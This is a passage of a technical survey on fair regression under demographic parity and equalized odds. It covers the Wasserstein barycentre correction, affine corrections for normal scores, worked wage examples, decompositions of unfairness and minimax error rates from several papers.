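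### The barycentre theorem

*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) derives the most accurate score under squared loss that satisfies demographic parity. A candidate's rank is the share of their own group whose predicted market salary is no higher than theirs. Their fair salary is the average of the predicted salaries at that rank in every group, weighted by each group's share of the population. If two groups are equally large and their 80th percentiles are 50,000 and 70,000, everyone at the 80th percentile of either group gets a recommendation of 60,000.

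Let $p_a$ be the population share of group $a$, and let $F_a$ and $Q_a$ be the cumulative distribution function and quantile function of $\eta$ in that group. The fair score for a person in group $a$ is

$$R_{DP} = \bar Q\big(F_a(\eta)\big), \qquad \bar Q(u) = \sum_b p_b\,Q_b(u).$$

The averaged quantile function $\bar Q$ describes the barycentre of the groups' distributions. Moving from $\eta$ to $R_{DP}$ raises the squared error by exactly

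$$U(\eta) = \sum_a p_a\,W_2^2(\nu_a,\bar\nu) = \sum_a p_a\int_0^1 \big(Q_a(u)-\bar Q(u)\big)^2\,du,$$

where $\nu_a$ is the distribution of $\eta$ in group $a$ and $\bar\nu$ is the barycentre. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet independently proved a similar theorem that also covers outcomes with several components.

The proof has three steps:

1. Fix one distribution that the fair scores will have in every group. Within a group, the cheapest way to reach it is to keep everyone's rank. If $\eta$ is $x$ for one person and $x' > x$ for another, giving them the scores $r' > r$ in reverse order costs $2(x'-x)(r'-r)$ more than giving them in the right order. The mean squared change when everyone keeps their rank is the squared $W_2$ distance.
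2. Choose the shared distribution. At each rank $u$, the number with the smallest weighted squared distance to the groups' quantiles is their weighted mean, $\bar Q(u)$. Each $Q_a$ rises with $u$, so $\bar Q$ does too and is a valid quantile function.
3. Check that a score can achieve this. If $\eta$ has no atoms in group $a$, the ranks $F_a(\eta)$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $\bar Q(F_a(\eta))$ has the same distribution in every group.

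The theorem needs the no-atoms condition because people with exactly the same $\eta$ share a rank, and no function of $\eta$ can separate them. Finite second moments keep the squared distances finite. The predictor must also take each person's group as input so that it can apply the right $F_a$. Chzhen and colleagues assume that $\eta$ has a density in each group, and *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-Off in Regression* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) weakens this to no atoms. The theorem doesn't assume normality or a linear model.

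Chzhen and Schreuder also note that the correction never reverses the order of two people in the same group, because $F_a$ and $\bar Q$ never decrease. They add that it leaves the average recommendation across the population unchanged, so a company that switches from $\eta$ to $R_{DP}$ has the same expected wage bill.

### How normality simplifies the correction

Suppose $\eta$ is normal in each group $a$, with mean $m_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$. Tierny and colleagues substitute this into the theorem. $\Phi$ denotes the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

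1. A person's rank is $F_a(\eta) = \Phi\big((\eta-m_a)/\sigma_a\big)$.
2. The score at rank $u$ in group $b$ is $Q_b(u) = m_b + \sigma_b\,\Phi^{-1}(u)$.
3. The weighted average over groups is $\bar Q(u) = \bar m + \bar\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(u)$, where $\bar m = \sum_b p_b m_b$ and $\bar\sigma = \sum_b p_b\sigma_b$. The barycentre is therefore normal as well.
4. Inserting the rank from step 1 makes $\Phi^{-1}$ and $\Phi$ cancel.

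The result is the affine correction:

$$R_{DP} = \bar m + \bar\sigma\;\frac{\eta-m_a}{\sigma_a}.$$

The correction expresses each person's score as a number of standard deviations above or below their group's mean, then converts all the scores back to one common scale. The common spread $\bar\sigma$ is the average of the groups' standard deviations, not the square root of their average variance. Any other common spread would also give demographic parity, but with a larger error.

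The price simplifies too. At rank $u$, group $a$ lies $(m_a-\bar m) + (\sigma_a-\bar\sigma)\,\Phi^{-1}(u)$ away from the barycentre. Over all ranks, $\Phi^{-1}(u)$ has mean 0 and mean square 1, so the squared gap averages $(m_a-\bar m)^2 + (\sigma_a-\bar\sigma)^2$. Weighting by group share gives

$$U(\eta) = \mathrm{Var}(m_A) + \mathrm{Var}(\sigma_A),$$

the variance of the group means plus the variance of the group standard deviations. Under joint normality, demographic parity cost $\rho_{AY}^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, which is the variance of the average outcome across values of the attribute. That matches the term for the means. The term for the spreads was absent because joint normality gives $\eta$ the same spread at every value of $A$.

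### An example with hourly wages

Suppose that $\eta$ is a predicted hourly wage and that two equally large groups have the distributions $N(10, 2^2)$ and $N(14, 4^2)$. The barycentre is $N(12, 3^2)$. The corrected wage is $1.5\eta - 3$ in the lower-paid group and $0.75\eta + 1.5$ in the higher-paid group. People one standard deviation above their own group's mean, at 12 and 18, both get 15. The variance of the group means is 4 and the variance of the group standard deviations is 1, so the correction increases the mean squared error by 5.

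Equalizing only the means accounts for 4 of those 5 units. It gives both groups a mean of 12 but does not change their spreads, so 2.3% of the lower-paid group and 15.9% of the other get more than 16 an hour. The full correction makes this share 9.1% in both groups.

The full correction lowers wages for the bottom 2.3% of the lower-paid group and raises them for the bottom 2.3% of the other group. This happens because the two groups' quantiles cross at a wage of 6, two standard deviations below each mean. Below that point, the lower-paid group has the higher wage at each rank.

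Group sizes also matter. If the lower-paid group is only 10% of the population, the barycentre is $N(13.6, 3.8^2)$, close to the majority's distribution, and the increase in squared error falls to 1.8. Chzhen and Schreuder discuss two alternatives to population weights. Equal weights move both groups equally far, here to $N(12, 3^2)$. Weights inversely proportional to group size move the majority most of the way towards the minority, here to $N(10.4, 2.2^2)$. Each choice is optimal if the error is weighted in the same way. Over the actual population, though, equal weights raise the squared error by 5 and inverse weights raise it by 14.6, compared with 1.8 for population weights. They also lower the average wage from 13.6 to 12 and 10.4 respectively.

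### Three linear models

Three papers derive fair scores from linear models that differ in how the group affects the features and the outcome.

| Model | Intercept | Slopes | Feature means | Feature covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chzhen and Schreuder | Differs by group | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Fukuchi and Sakuma | None | Differ by group | Differ by group | Shared, with equal variances and no correlations |
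| Tierny and colleagues | Differs by group | Shared | Differ by group | Differs by group |

Chzhen and Schreuder's model is $Y = \beta^\top X + b_A + \text{noise}$, with normal features that have the same distribution in every group. Only the intercept $b_a$ separates the groups, so their scores have equal spreads, and the fair score replaces each intercept with the average one:

$$R_{DP} = \beta^\top X + \sum_b p_b\,b_b.$$

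This formula doesn't require normal features. The features have the same distribution in every group, so the groups' scores differ only by a shift, whatever that distribution is. Chzhen and Schreuder need normality for their error rates. The more serious restriction is that the features cannot act as proxies for the group, a condition that Tierny and colleagues say rarely holds in real data.

Fukuchi and Sakuma (2023), in *Demographic Parity Constrained Minimax Optimal Regression under Linear Model*, let the slopes and the feature means differ by group. Their model is $Y = \beta_A^\top X + \text{noise}$, where the features in group $a$ are normal with mean $\mu_a$, and all have the same variance and no correlation with each other. The standard deviation of the score is then proportional to the length of the slope vector, $\lVert\beta_a\rVert$, and the affine correction becomes

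$$R_{DP} = \Big(\sum_b p_b\lVert\beta_b\rVert\Big)\,\frac{\beta_a^\top(X-\mu_a)}{\lVert\beta_a\rVert} + \sum_b p_b\,\beta_b^\top\mu_b.$$

They illustrate the model with working hours as the feature and the hourly wage as its slope. Suppose that two equally large groups earn 20 and 30 an hour and work 35 and 40 hours a week on average. If hours vary equally in both groups, the unequal wages make weekly pay more spread out in the second. The fair score is the average weekly pay of 950 plus 25 for each hour a person works above their own group's average. For 40 hours of work, someone in the first group gets 1,075 and someone in the second gets 950. Demographic parity requires equal distributions of pay, so the fair score has to offset the differences in both hours and wages.

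Fukuchi and Sakuma list group-specific base salaries among the biases their model covers. But their equation has no intercept, and a constant feature cannot replace it because every feature has the same positive variance. This is easy to fix, since adding an intercept only changes the group's mean score.

Tierny and colleagues use shared slopes and let the covariance matrix $\Sigma_a$ of the features differ by group:

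$$Y = \beta^\top X + \gamma A + \beta_0 + \text{noise}, \qquad X \mid A=a \;\sim\; N(\mu_a,\Sigma_a).$$

The score in group $a$ has mean $m_a = \beta^\top\mu_a + \gamma a + \beta_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a = \sqrt{\beta^\top\Sigma_a\beta}$. These standard deviations can differ even when every feature has the same mean and variance in both groups. For example, two features with slope 1 and variance 1 give a standard deviation of 1.41 in a group where they are uncorrelated and 1.84 in a group where their correlation is 0.7.

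Within each group, the fair score multiplies all the slopes by the same factor, $\bar\sigma/\sigma_a$, and changes the intercept. The relative importance of the features stays the same, so the ranking within the group does too.

None of these models contains the others. Tierny and colleagues allow covariances to differ between groups but not slopes, while Fukuchi and Sakuma do the reverse. The affine correction allows both to differ, because its derivation uses only the normality of $\eta$ within each group. When intercepts, slopes, means and covariances all vary by group, the correction uses $m_a = b_a + \beta_a^\top\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a^2 = \beta_a^\top\Sigma_a\beta_a$. All three papers also assume normal noise in $Y$, but the formula does not depend on the noise.

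### Splitting unfairness by source

Chzhen and Schreuder use the weighted squared distance to the barycentre as a measure of unfairness for any score, not only for $\eta$. Tierny and colleagues apply this measure to a linear score with slopes $\beta$ and group coefficient $\gamma$. Under their model it splits into four terms:

$$U = \underbrace{\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(A)}_{\text{direct mean}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\beta^\top\mu_A)}_{\text{indirect mean}} + \underbrace{2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,\beta^\top\mu_A)}_{\text{interaction}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sqrt{\beta^\top\Sigma_A\beta}\Big)}_{\text{indirect structural}}.$$

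The direct term comes from using group membership as a predictor, and the indirect mean term comes from differences in average features between groups. The interaction term is positive when these two effects shift the group means in the same direction and negative when they offset each other. These three terms sum to the variance of the group means. The structural term is the variance of the group standard deviations.

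The interaction term can be negative, so the terms are not shares of a whole. In the wage example, the means differ by 4. If features account for 3 of this and the group coefficient for 1, the direct, indirect and interaction terms are 0.25, 2.25 and 1.5. If features favour the second group by 6 and the group coefficient favours the first by 2, the terms are 1, 9 and −6. In both cases the terms add up to an unfairness in the means of 4, but in the second, deleting the group coefficient would raise it to 9.

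With more than two groups, the term $\gamma A$ means that the direct effect changes by the same amount from each group number to the next, which makes little sense for race. Using a separate intercept $b_a$ for each group removes the problem, and the direct term becomes $\mathrm{Var}(b_A)$.

The structural term measures how widely predictions vary within each group, not how accurate they are, though Tierny and colleagues describe it as a difference in predictive certainty. The noise in their model has the same variance in every group, so $\eta$ is equally accurate across groups even when the structural term is large.

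Tierny and colleagues also propose an approximate breakdown by feature, for features that are uncorrelated within each group. It replaces the variance of the standard deviations with $\mathrm{Var}(\sigma_A^2)/(4E[\sigma_A^2])$, which gives 0.9 instead of 1 in the wage example. It also drops the terms that involve two features at once, which they consider acceptable when each feature's own contribution is much larger. With two groups, this condition can easily fail. If ten features each favour the same group by the same amount, their separate contributions add up to only a tenth of the indirect mean term, so the breakdown can badly understate the combined effect of many small proxies.

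### Partial corrections

An organisation may want to reduce unfairness without paying the full price. Chzhen and Schreuder ask for the most accurate score whose unfairness is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the original, $U(R) \le \varepsilon\,U(\eta)$. (This $\varepsilon$ is not the share of the score's variance that Lin and Booth limit.) The answer is a weighted average of the fair and unconstrained scores:

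$$R_\varepsilon = (1-\sqrt\varepsilon)\,R_{DP} + \sqrt\varepsilon\,\eta, \qquad E[(\eta-R_\varepsilon)^2] = (1-\sqrt\varepsilon)^2\,U(\eta).$$

The proof treats each group's distribution as a point, with $W_2$ as the distance between points. The root mean squared distance from the groups to their barycentre is $\sqrt{U(\eta)}$. If the new scores may lie at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon\,U(\eta)}$ from a common barycentre, the triangle inequality implies that the groups must move at least $(1-\sqrt\varepsilon)\sqrt{U(\eta)}$. Averaging $R_{DP}$ with $\eta$ achieves this minimum because it moves every group straight towards the original barycentre.

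When scores are normal within groups, Tierny and colleagues show that the partial correction is affine too. The mean in group $a$ becomes $(1-\sqrt\varepsilon)\,\bar m + \sqrt\varepsilon\,m_a$, and the standard deviation becomes $(1-\sqrt\varepsilon)\,\bar\sigma + \sqrt\varepsilon\,\sigma_a$. The variances of the means and of the standard deviations across groups are therefore both multiplied by $\varepsilon$.

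Chzhen and Schreuder stress that halving the unfairness $U$ adds only about 8.6% of the error that full parity adds. However, $U$ is in squared units, so at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the gap between average wages is still $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 71%, of what it was. Halving that gap requires $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and adds a quarter of the error that full parity adds. The table shows the options for the two groups with wages $N(10,2^2)$ and $N(14,4^2)$.

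| Correction | Group distributions | Added error | Remaining $U$ | KS distance | Share above 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $N(10,\,2^2)$, $N(14,\,4^2)$ | 0 | 5 | 0.54 | 0.1%, 30.9% |
| $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $N(10.6,\,2.3^2)$, $N(13.4,\,3.7^2)$ | 0.43 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.9%, 24.3% |
| $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | $N(11,\,2.5^2)$, $N(13,\,3.5^2)$ | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.29 | 2.3%, 19.6% |
| Equal means only | $N(12,\,2^2)$, $N(12,\,4^2)$ | 4 | 1 | 0.16 | 2.3%, 15.9% |
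| Full parity | $N(12,\,3^2)$ in both | 5 | 0 | 0 | 9.1%, 9.1% |

Chzhen and Schreuder prove that any score that improves on $R_\varepsilon$ in either error or $U$ is worse in the other. Equalizing only the means is inefficient by this standard, because it leaves $U = 1$ with an error of 4, while the partial correction with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ reaches the same $U$ with an error of 1.53. But that partial correction leaves a gap of 1.8 in average wages, whereas equalizing the means leaves none, so $U$ is the wrong measure to optimise if the concern is average pay.

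The KS distance falls more slowly than $U$, from 0.54 to 0.40 when $U$ halves. Chzhen and Schreuder prefer $U$ partly because it reflects the size of the gaps. Doubling every wage doubles the pay gap and quadruples $U$ but leaves the KS distance unchanged. Chzhen and Schreuder also show that when scores have bounded densities, the KS version of unfairness is at most a constant times $U^{1/4}$. This guarantee is weak because, even if the constant stays fixed, $U$ must fall to a sixteenth of its value to halve the bound.

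### Results that depend on the shape of the distributions

The formulas for the barycentre and the resulting increase in squared error, and the interpolation with $\sqrt\varepsilon$, hold for any distribution that meets the conditions on atoms and second moments. So do the preserved ranking and the unchanged average. Skewed wages change the quantiles that enter the formulas, but the theorems still apply.

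The affine form and the two-moment split of $U$ require the groups' distributions to differ only in location and scale. Both results hold if every group is normal, but also if all groups belong to any other single location-scale family, because $\Phi$ cancels out of the derivation.

When the groups' score distributions differ in shape, the affine correction still equalizes their means and standard deviations with the smallest possible mean squared change to the scores. This is because, for a given target mean and standard deviation, the change is smallest when the new score is perfectly correlated with the old one, and therefore a linear function of it. The minimum is still $\mathrm{Var}(m_A)+\mathrm{Var}(\sigma_A)$. But equal means and standard deviations no longer imply demographic parity, so this sum is only a lower bound on $U(\eta)$. If an audit reports the sum as total unfairness, the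 result can be zero even when the score has very different tails in two groups.

Estimating the ranks and quantiles from data avoids the shape assumption. Chzhen and colleagues do this using only features and group labels, without outcomes. They split each group's sample in half, use one half for the ranks and the other for the quantiles, and add a tiny amount of random noise to each score to break ties and so remove atoms. For any data distribution and any initial predictor, the expected KS distance between two groups is then at most $6/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the sample size of the smaller group. The bound is 0.06 for 10,000 people but 0.60 for 100, which is a weak guarantee. The affine correction estimates only two numbers per group, so it may be better for small groups whose scores have similar shapes.

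### When the predictor may not use the group

All these corrections require a person's group label. If the law forbids using it or it is missing, a person's rank within their group can't be computed. Normality doesn't help, because the affine correction still requires that group's $m_a$ and $\sigma_a$. For two groups, Divol and Gaucher show that the best fair score still solves a barycentre problem but has no explicit formula. The score depends on $\eta(x) = E[Y \mid X=x]$ and on a number proportional to $P(A=1 \mid x)/p_1 - P(A=2 \mid x)/p_2$, which measures how much more typical the features are of group 1 than of group 2. Two candidates from the same group with the same expected salary can therefore get different recommendations.

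Divol and Gaucher also prove that if $\eta(X)$ violates demographic parity and no combination of features reveals the group with certainty, every fair score that ignores the group must reverse the order of some people in the same group or give them equal scores. A score that kept the order would be the same increasing function of $\eta$ in both groups, so it could have the same distribution in both groups only if $\eta$ did too. Banning the use of the group can therefore result in a lower score for a better-qualified member of a disadvantaged group than for a less-qualified member of the same group, which never happens with the barycentre correction.

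## Error rates proved for normal features

The formulas for the optimal fair score contain group means, slopes and quantiles, which an organisation has to estimate from data. Estimation adds error and can leave a supposedly fair score slightly unfair. Several papers bound these effects for normal features.

### Minimax rates

A minimax rate describes how quickly the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee shrinks as the sample grows. For a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible data distributions, that error is

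$$\mathcal{E}_n(\mathcal{P}) = \inf_{\hat R}\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ E_P[\text{error of } \hat R],$$

where $\hat R$ ranges over methods that turn $n$ records into a score. In fair regression, only methods that meet the fairness requirement throughout $\mathcal{P}$ count. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) defines this error for a general set of distributions, while the two minimax results below take $\mathcal{P}$ to be a set of normal models.

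To prove an upper bound, one chooses a method and bounds its error for every distribution in $\mathcal{P}$. A lower bound shows that no method can guarantee a smaller error across $\mathcal{P}$. The usual proof uses distributions that require different scores but are so similar that no method can reliably distinguish them using $n$ records.

The lower bound still holds if $\mathcal{P}$ grows to include skewed data, because the worst case over a larger set cannot be easier, and any method that is fair on all of it is also fair on the normal models inside it. The upper bound may fail, because the chosen method may do badly on the new distributions. However, the lower bound applies only to the worst case, and some non-normal data are easier. For example, if the noise is uniform over a known range, the squared error in estimating a group's intercept can fall like $1/n^2$ instead of $1/n$.

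### Group-specific intercepts

Chzhen and Schreuder prove a rate for their linear model, in which the features have the same normal distribution in every group and only the intercepts differ. Let $d$ be the number of features, $M$ the number of groups and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the normal noise. Their method fits least squares and shrinks the estimated intercepts towards their average. For a partial correction that leaves a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the unfairness $U(\eta)$, the squared distance from $\eta$ is, up to constant factors,

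$$\max\left\{\frac{\sigma^2(d+M)}{n},\ (1-\sqrt\varepsilon)^2\,U(\eta)\right\}.$$

The first term is the estimation error, where $d+M$ is the number of slopes and intercepts. The second is the error added by the fairness constraint, which more data cannot reduce. Since $\sigma^2(d+M)/n$ is also the rate without the constraint, fairness does not slow learning in this model. With ten features, five groups and $U(\eta) = \sigma^2$, least squares has an estimation error of about $15\sigma^2/n$. At 1,500 people, that is 1% of the error added by requiring full parity.

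Shrinking the intercepts by a factor of exactly $\sqrt\varepsilon$ can leave the predictions above the unfairness limit, because the estimated intercepts are noisy. This happened in almost half of the runs when Chzhen and Schreuder simulated 500 people in five groups. They therefore add a safety margin. They reduce the standard deviation of the fitted intercepts across groups, $u$, to $\sqrt\varepsilon\,(u-a)$ instead of $\sqrt\varepsilon\,u$, where $a$ is proportional to the noise level $\sigma$ and shrinks like $\sqrt{(d+M)/n}$. If $u$ is below $a$, they impose full parity. Computing $a$ requires knowing $\sigma$ or an upper bound on it.

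In the simulation, the margin consistently reduced unfairness but increased the error. The simulation used a smaller margin than the theorem specifies, because the proven margin was too conservative. The theorem's sample-size condition also requires about 3,100 people for a 95% guarantee in this setting, not 500. Even without the terms for the confidence level, the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of almost 50,000 or more. The bounds therefore establish how the error scales with $d$, $M$ and $n$, but are little help in choosing a sample size.

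Some parts of this result depend less on normality than others. The general lower bound, which combines the unconstrained rate with the extra error due to the fairness constraint, requires only that $\eta$ have no atoms and a finite second moment in each group. The link between unfairness and the spread of the intercepts requires only that the features have the same distribution in every group. Normal features and noise make large estimation errors exponentially rare, so guaranteeing the result with failure probability $\delta$ adds only a term of order $\sigma^2\log(1/\delta)/n$. If the noise has only finite variance, least squares keeps its typical rate in large samples, but this extra term can grow to order $\sigma^2/(\delta n)$. For $\delta = 0.001$, the factor multiplying $\sigma^2/n$ rises from about 7 to 1,000.

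### Group-specific slopes

Fukuchi and Sakuma let slopes and feature means differ by group. They measure the squared distance from the optimal fair score, not from $\eta$, so the price of fairness drops out and the error can go to zero. Their lower and upper bounds are of order

$$\frac{\sigma^2B^2dM}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\max\{\sigma^2B^2dM,\ \sigma_X^2B^2M,\ B^2m^2\}}{n}.$$

Here $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of each feature, $m$ limits the length of the vectors of group means, and $B$ measures how much the slopes vary. The bounds match only when the first term in the maximum is the largest. A feature such as weekly working hours, whose mean is far from zero, can make the last term larger. Fukuchi and Sakuma leave closing this gap to future work.

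The factor $dM$ replaces $d+M$ because each group needs its own slope vector. With ten features and five groups, it is 50 instead of 15. The factor $B^2$ comes from the fairness correction. Let $b_a$ be the length of group $a$'s slope vector and $\bar b$ the weighted average length. The fair score keeps the direction of the group's slopes but stretches or shrinks their length to $\bar b$. With $np_a$ people in the group, the squared error in the direction is of order $\sigma^2d/(\sigma_X^2b_a^2np_a)$. The group's contribution to the total error is therefore of order

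$$p_a\,\sigma_X^2\,\bar b^2\cdot\frac{\sigma^2d}{\sigma_X^2\,b_a^2\,np_a} = \frac{\sigma^2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\bar b^2}{b_a^2}.$$

Summing over the groups gives $\sigma^2dM/n$ times the average of $\bar b^2/b_a^2$. By definition, $B^2$ is at least this average, and $B$ is at least the length of the longest slope vector. With two groups of equal size, the average is 1 if both slope vectors have length 1, and about 15 if one of them has length 0.1 instead. If the features barely predict pay in one group, demographic parity requires stretching that group's small predicted differences to the common spread, which also magnifies their estimation error. Fukuchi and Sakuma conclude that correcting differences in spread makes learning harder, while correcting differences in means may not.

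The proof of the upper bound assumes normal noise, so the estimated slopes are normally distributed around the true ones. It then bounds the errors in the length and direction of the slope vector. The bound for the direction has a constant of $84e^{10}$, about 1.9 million. The squared distance between two unit vectors is at most 4, so for ten features and $\sigma = \sigma_Xb_a$, the bound gives no information until a group has more than 4.6 million people.

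The fairness guarantee for the estimated score also depends on normality. When the features are normal, uncorrelated and have equal variance, every weighted sum whose weight vector has length 1 has the same distribution around its mean. The groups' scores therefore have the same shape and spread even if the direction of that vector is badly estimated, and only errors in the estimated feature means cause unfairness. The $W_2$ distance between groups shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. With independent but skewed features, the shape of a weighted sum depends on its weights, so the groups' scores can differ no matter how large the sample is.

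To prove the lower bound, Fukuchi and Sakuma build many normal models whose slopes have the same lengths but slightly different directions. They calculate how well $n$ records can distinguish these models and how far apart their fair scores are. The bound also holds for any broader class of distributions that contains these models.

### A fairness penalty with a simple formula

In *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions*, Wegel, Kovačević and colleagues (2025) study problems with far more features than labelled records. They want to estimate the whole Pareto set, all the scores for which less error would require more unfairness. Their fairness example has two groups of equal size, with feature means $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Within each group, the features are normal and uncorrelated, with variance 1. The outcome is $\beta^\top X$ plus normal noise, and only $s$ of the $d$ slopes in $\beta$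 are nonzero.

A score $w^\top X$ that does not use the group directly is then $N(\mu^\top w, \lVert w\rVert^2)$ in one group and $N(-\mu^\top w, \lVert w\rVert^2)$ in the other. The spreads are equal, so the Wasserstein unfairness is just the variance of the group means:

$$U = (\mu^\top w)^2.$$

This penalty depends on the data only through $\mu$, and it is quadratic in the weights. Putting weight $\lambda<1$ on unfairness and $1-\lambda$ on squared error gives an explicit solution:

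$$w_\lambda = \beta - \frac{\lambda\,\mu^\top\beta}{1-\lambda+\lVert\mu\rVert^2}\;\mu.$$

The fair weights usually have many nonzero entries even if $\beta$ has few, because $\mu$ can have many. Methods that push most of the weights in $w$ to zero are therefore unsuitable. Wegel and colleagues instead estimate $\beta$ with such a method, estimate $\mu$ separately, and combine the two. With $n$ labelled records and $N$ records without outcomes, the distance between the estimated and true weights is at most of order

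$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{s\log d}{n}} + \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n+N}}.$$

With 1,000 features of which ten matter, $s\log d$ is only 69, so the number of labelled records has to be large compared with 69, while the total number of records has to be large compared with 1,000. This helps in practice because features and group labels without outcomes are often cheaper to collect. The bound becomes useless as $\lambda$ approaches 1, which corresponds to full parity. Wegel and colleagues also prove that unlabelled data can be necessary, but for a different problem with two regressions and unknown covariance matrices.

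The formula $U = (\mu^\top w)^2$ requires only that the features have the same distribution around the group mean in both groups, so they need not be normal. If the spread or shape of that distribution differs between groups, a penalty of zero no longer guarantees parity.

### Explained variance that parity removes

The comparison by Lin and Booth of explained variance before and after residualizing, given earlier for one feature and two groups, extends to many features and groups. The features are normal within groups, with shared covariances, and some may have the same mean in every group. If $m_A$ is the group's average predicted outcome, the general theorem amounts to

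$$R^2_{\text{before}} - R^2_{\text{after}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(m_A)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

plus sampling error of order $1/\sqrt n$. Like the one-feature formulas, this one remains valid for skewed features, but the sampling error depends on the tails. Its usual rate requires finite fourth moments, which very heavy-tailed insurance claims may not have.

Normality matters much more for the first step of Lin and Booth's method, recovering unrecorded group labels. They show that, for a single normal feature and two equally large groups, guessing 95% of labels correctly requires group means 3.3 standard deviations apart. At that gap, however, achieving parity by replacing the feature with its residual removes 73% of the variance the feature explained.

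### Guarantees without normality

Distribution-free guarantees match the $1/\sqrt n$ rate for fairness alone. Chzhen and colleagues' bound on the expected KS distance allows unbounded features and outcomes, although Fukuchi and Sakuma say that earlier theory cannot handle them. The bound relies on the fact that a new score is equally likely to take any rank among continuous scores drawn from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is. It does not limit the $W_2$ distance.

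Chzhen and colleagues also prove a stronger result for averages over repeated samples, where the gap between two groups' cumulative distributions is at most $2/(N+2)$. Here $N$ is the smaller group's sample size, and the gap is zero if the groups' samples are equally large. Chzhen and Schreuder modify the method to make this average gap zero for any sample sizes. But an organisation uses only one sample, which may favour one group even if another sample would favour the other.

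*Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for any initial predictor, with a bound of order $\sqrt{1/N} + K^2/N$ for $N$ unlabelled records. The second term comes from working on a grid of resolution $K$. At $K = 100$ and 10,000 records it equals 1, so a fine grid requires a much larger sample.

Accuracy guarantees need stronger assumptions. For their general post-processing method, Chzhen and Schreuder assume that $\eta$ lies in an interval in each group and that its density on that interval stays between two positive constants. This allows many shapes but excludes the normal distribution, whose density approaches zero in the tails. The method's mean absolute distance from the optimal fair score is then at most a constant times the initial predictor's error, plus a term of order $\sqrt{M/N}$, plus a negligible amount from the random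 noise that breaks ties. The bound on root mean squared error is weaker and may fall only like $n^{-1/4}$ when the initial predictor's mean absolute error falls like $n^{-1/2}$. To get close to $n^{-1/2}$, the initial predictor's largest error over all people must also be small.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, cover other losses as well as squared error. They fit a predictor in each group, convert its outputs to ranks within the group, and fit one increasing function from ranks to outcomes for everyone. Their theory assumes that the optimal function is bounded and has $k \ge 2$ bounded derivatives, that the loss has bounded derivatives, and that large errors in the first step are rare. With squared loss, bounded derivatives of the loss imply bounded outcomes.

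Feng and colleagues' bound on the root mean squared error falls like $n^{-(2k+1)/(2(2k+3))}$, even when the first step is arbitrarily accurate. For $k=2$ this is $n^{-5/14}$, so halving the bound takes about seven times as much data, compared with four times at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$. The rate approaches $n^{-1/2}$ as $k$ grows. They give no matching lower bound, so the slower rate may be due to the proof rather than the difficulty of the problem.

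| Accuracy guarantee | Rate for root mean squared estimation error | Covers normal scores? | Covers log-normal scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chzhen and Schreuder, linear model | $n^{-1/2}$ | Yes | No |
| Fukuchi and Sakuma | $n^{-1/2}$ | Yes | No |
| Chzhen and Schreuder, post-processing | $n^{-1/4}$ to nearly $n^{-1/2}$ | No | No |
| Feng and colleagues, $k=2$ | $n^{-5/14}$ at best | No | No |

Heavy-tailed noise is easier to handle than heavy-tailed scores. The Huber loss grows linearly for large errors, so its derivatives are bounded even if outcomes are not. Feng and colleagues tested it on simulated data in which a tenth of the noise values came from a normal distribution with 15 times the standard deviation of the rest. With 500 training records, their method reduced unfairness whether the group effect was small or large. Because the features were normal, the scores were unbounded,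 which violated the theorem's assumptions, but they were not skewed or heavy-tailed.

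## Equalized odds without normal noise

When the variables are jointly normal, any linear score that satisfies equalized correlations also satisfies equalized odds. Tang and Zhang show that this guarantee holds for any distribution of the protected attribute, but only if the noise in the feature and the noise in the outcome are both normal. If either noise term is not normal, then under fairly general conditions no linear score that uses the feature satisfies equalized odds exactly.

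### Normal noise is enough

Tang and Zhang's model has a single feature:

$$X = qA + E_X, \qquad Y = kA + cE_X + E.$$

Here $E_X$ is the part of the feature that the attribute does not explain, and $c$ is the feature's effect on the outcome. The attribute's total effect is $k$, whether it acts through the feature or through variables that nobody recorded. $E$ is the remaining noise in the outcome, and $A$, $E_X$ and $E$ are independent of each other. A linear score with weight $w$ on the feature and $w_A$ on the attribute is

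$$R = sA + wE_X, \qquad s = w_A + qw.$$

Equalized odds compares people with the same outcome. For someone with attribute $a$ and outcome $y$, the total noise $T = cE_X + E$ must equal $y - ka$. If $E_X$ and $E$ are both normal, the average of $E_X$ given $T$ is a straight line with slope

$$L = \frac{c\,\mathrm{Var}(E_X)}{c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(E_X)+\mathrm{Var}(E)},$$

and $E_X$ is normal around that line with the same variance at every $T$. The score is therefore normal with a constant variance and the mean

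$$E[R \mid A=a, Y=y] = sa + wL(y-ka) = wLy + (s-wLk)\,a.$$

The attribute drops out exactly when $s = wLk$. The earlier example with skill, age and salary has $q = 0.4$, $k = 0.5$ and $L = 0.533$, so $s = 0.267w$ and $w_A = -0.133w$, the same ratio as before.

The derivation doesn't use the distribution of $A$, so the attribute can be a group label. Suppose we replace age in the example with two equally large groups, coded $-1$ and $1$, and keep the slopes and the normal noise. The data are no longer jointly normal, but $X - 0.133A$ still satisfies equalized odds exactly.

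Substituting the model into the covariance equation of Woodworth and colleagues also gives $s = wLk$, whatever the distribution of $A$. Their rule therefore also works when $A$ is sex or race, if both noise terms are normal with the same variances in every group. It extends to several features if their noise terms are jointly normal. However, the proof that no nonlinear score does better does not apply here, because with two groups the average of $A$ given $Y$ is an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line.

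### Fairness by exact cancellation

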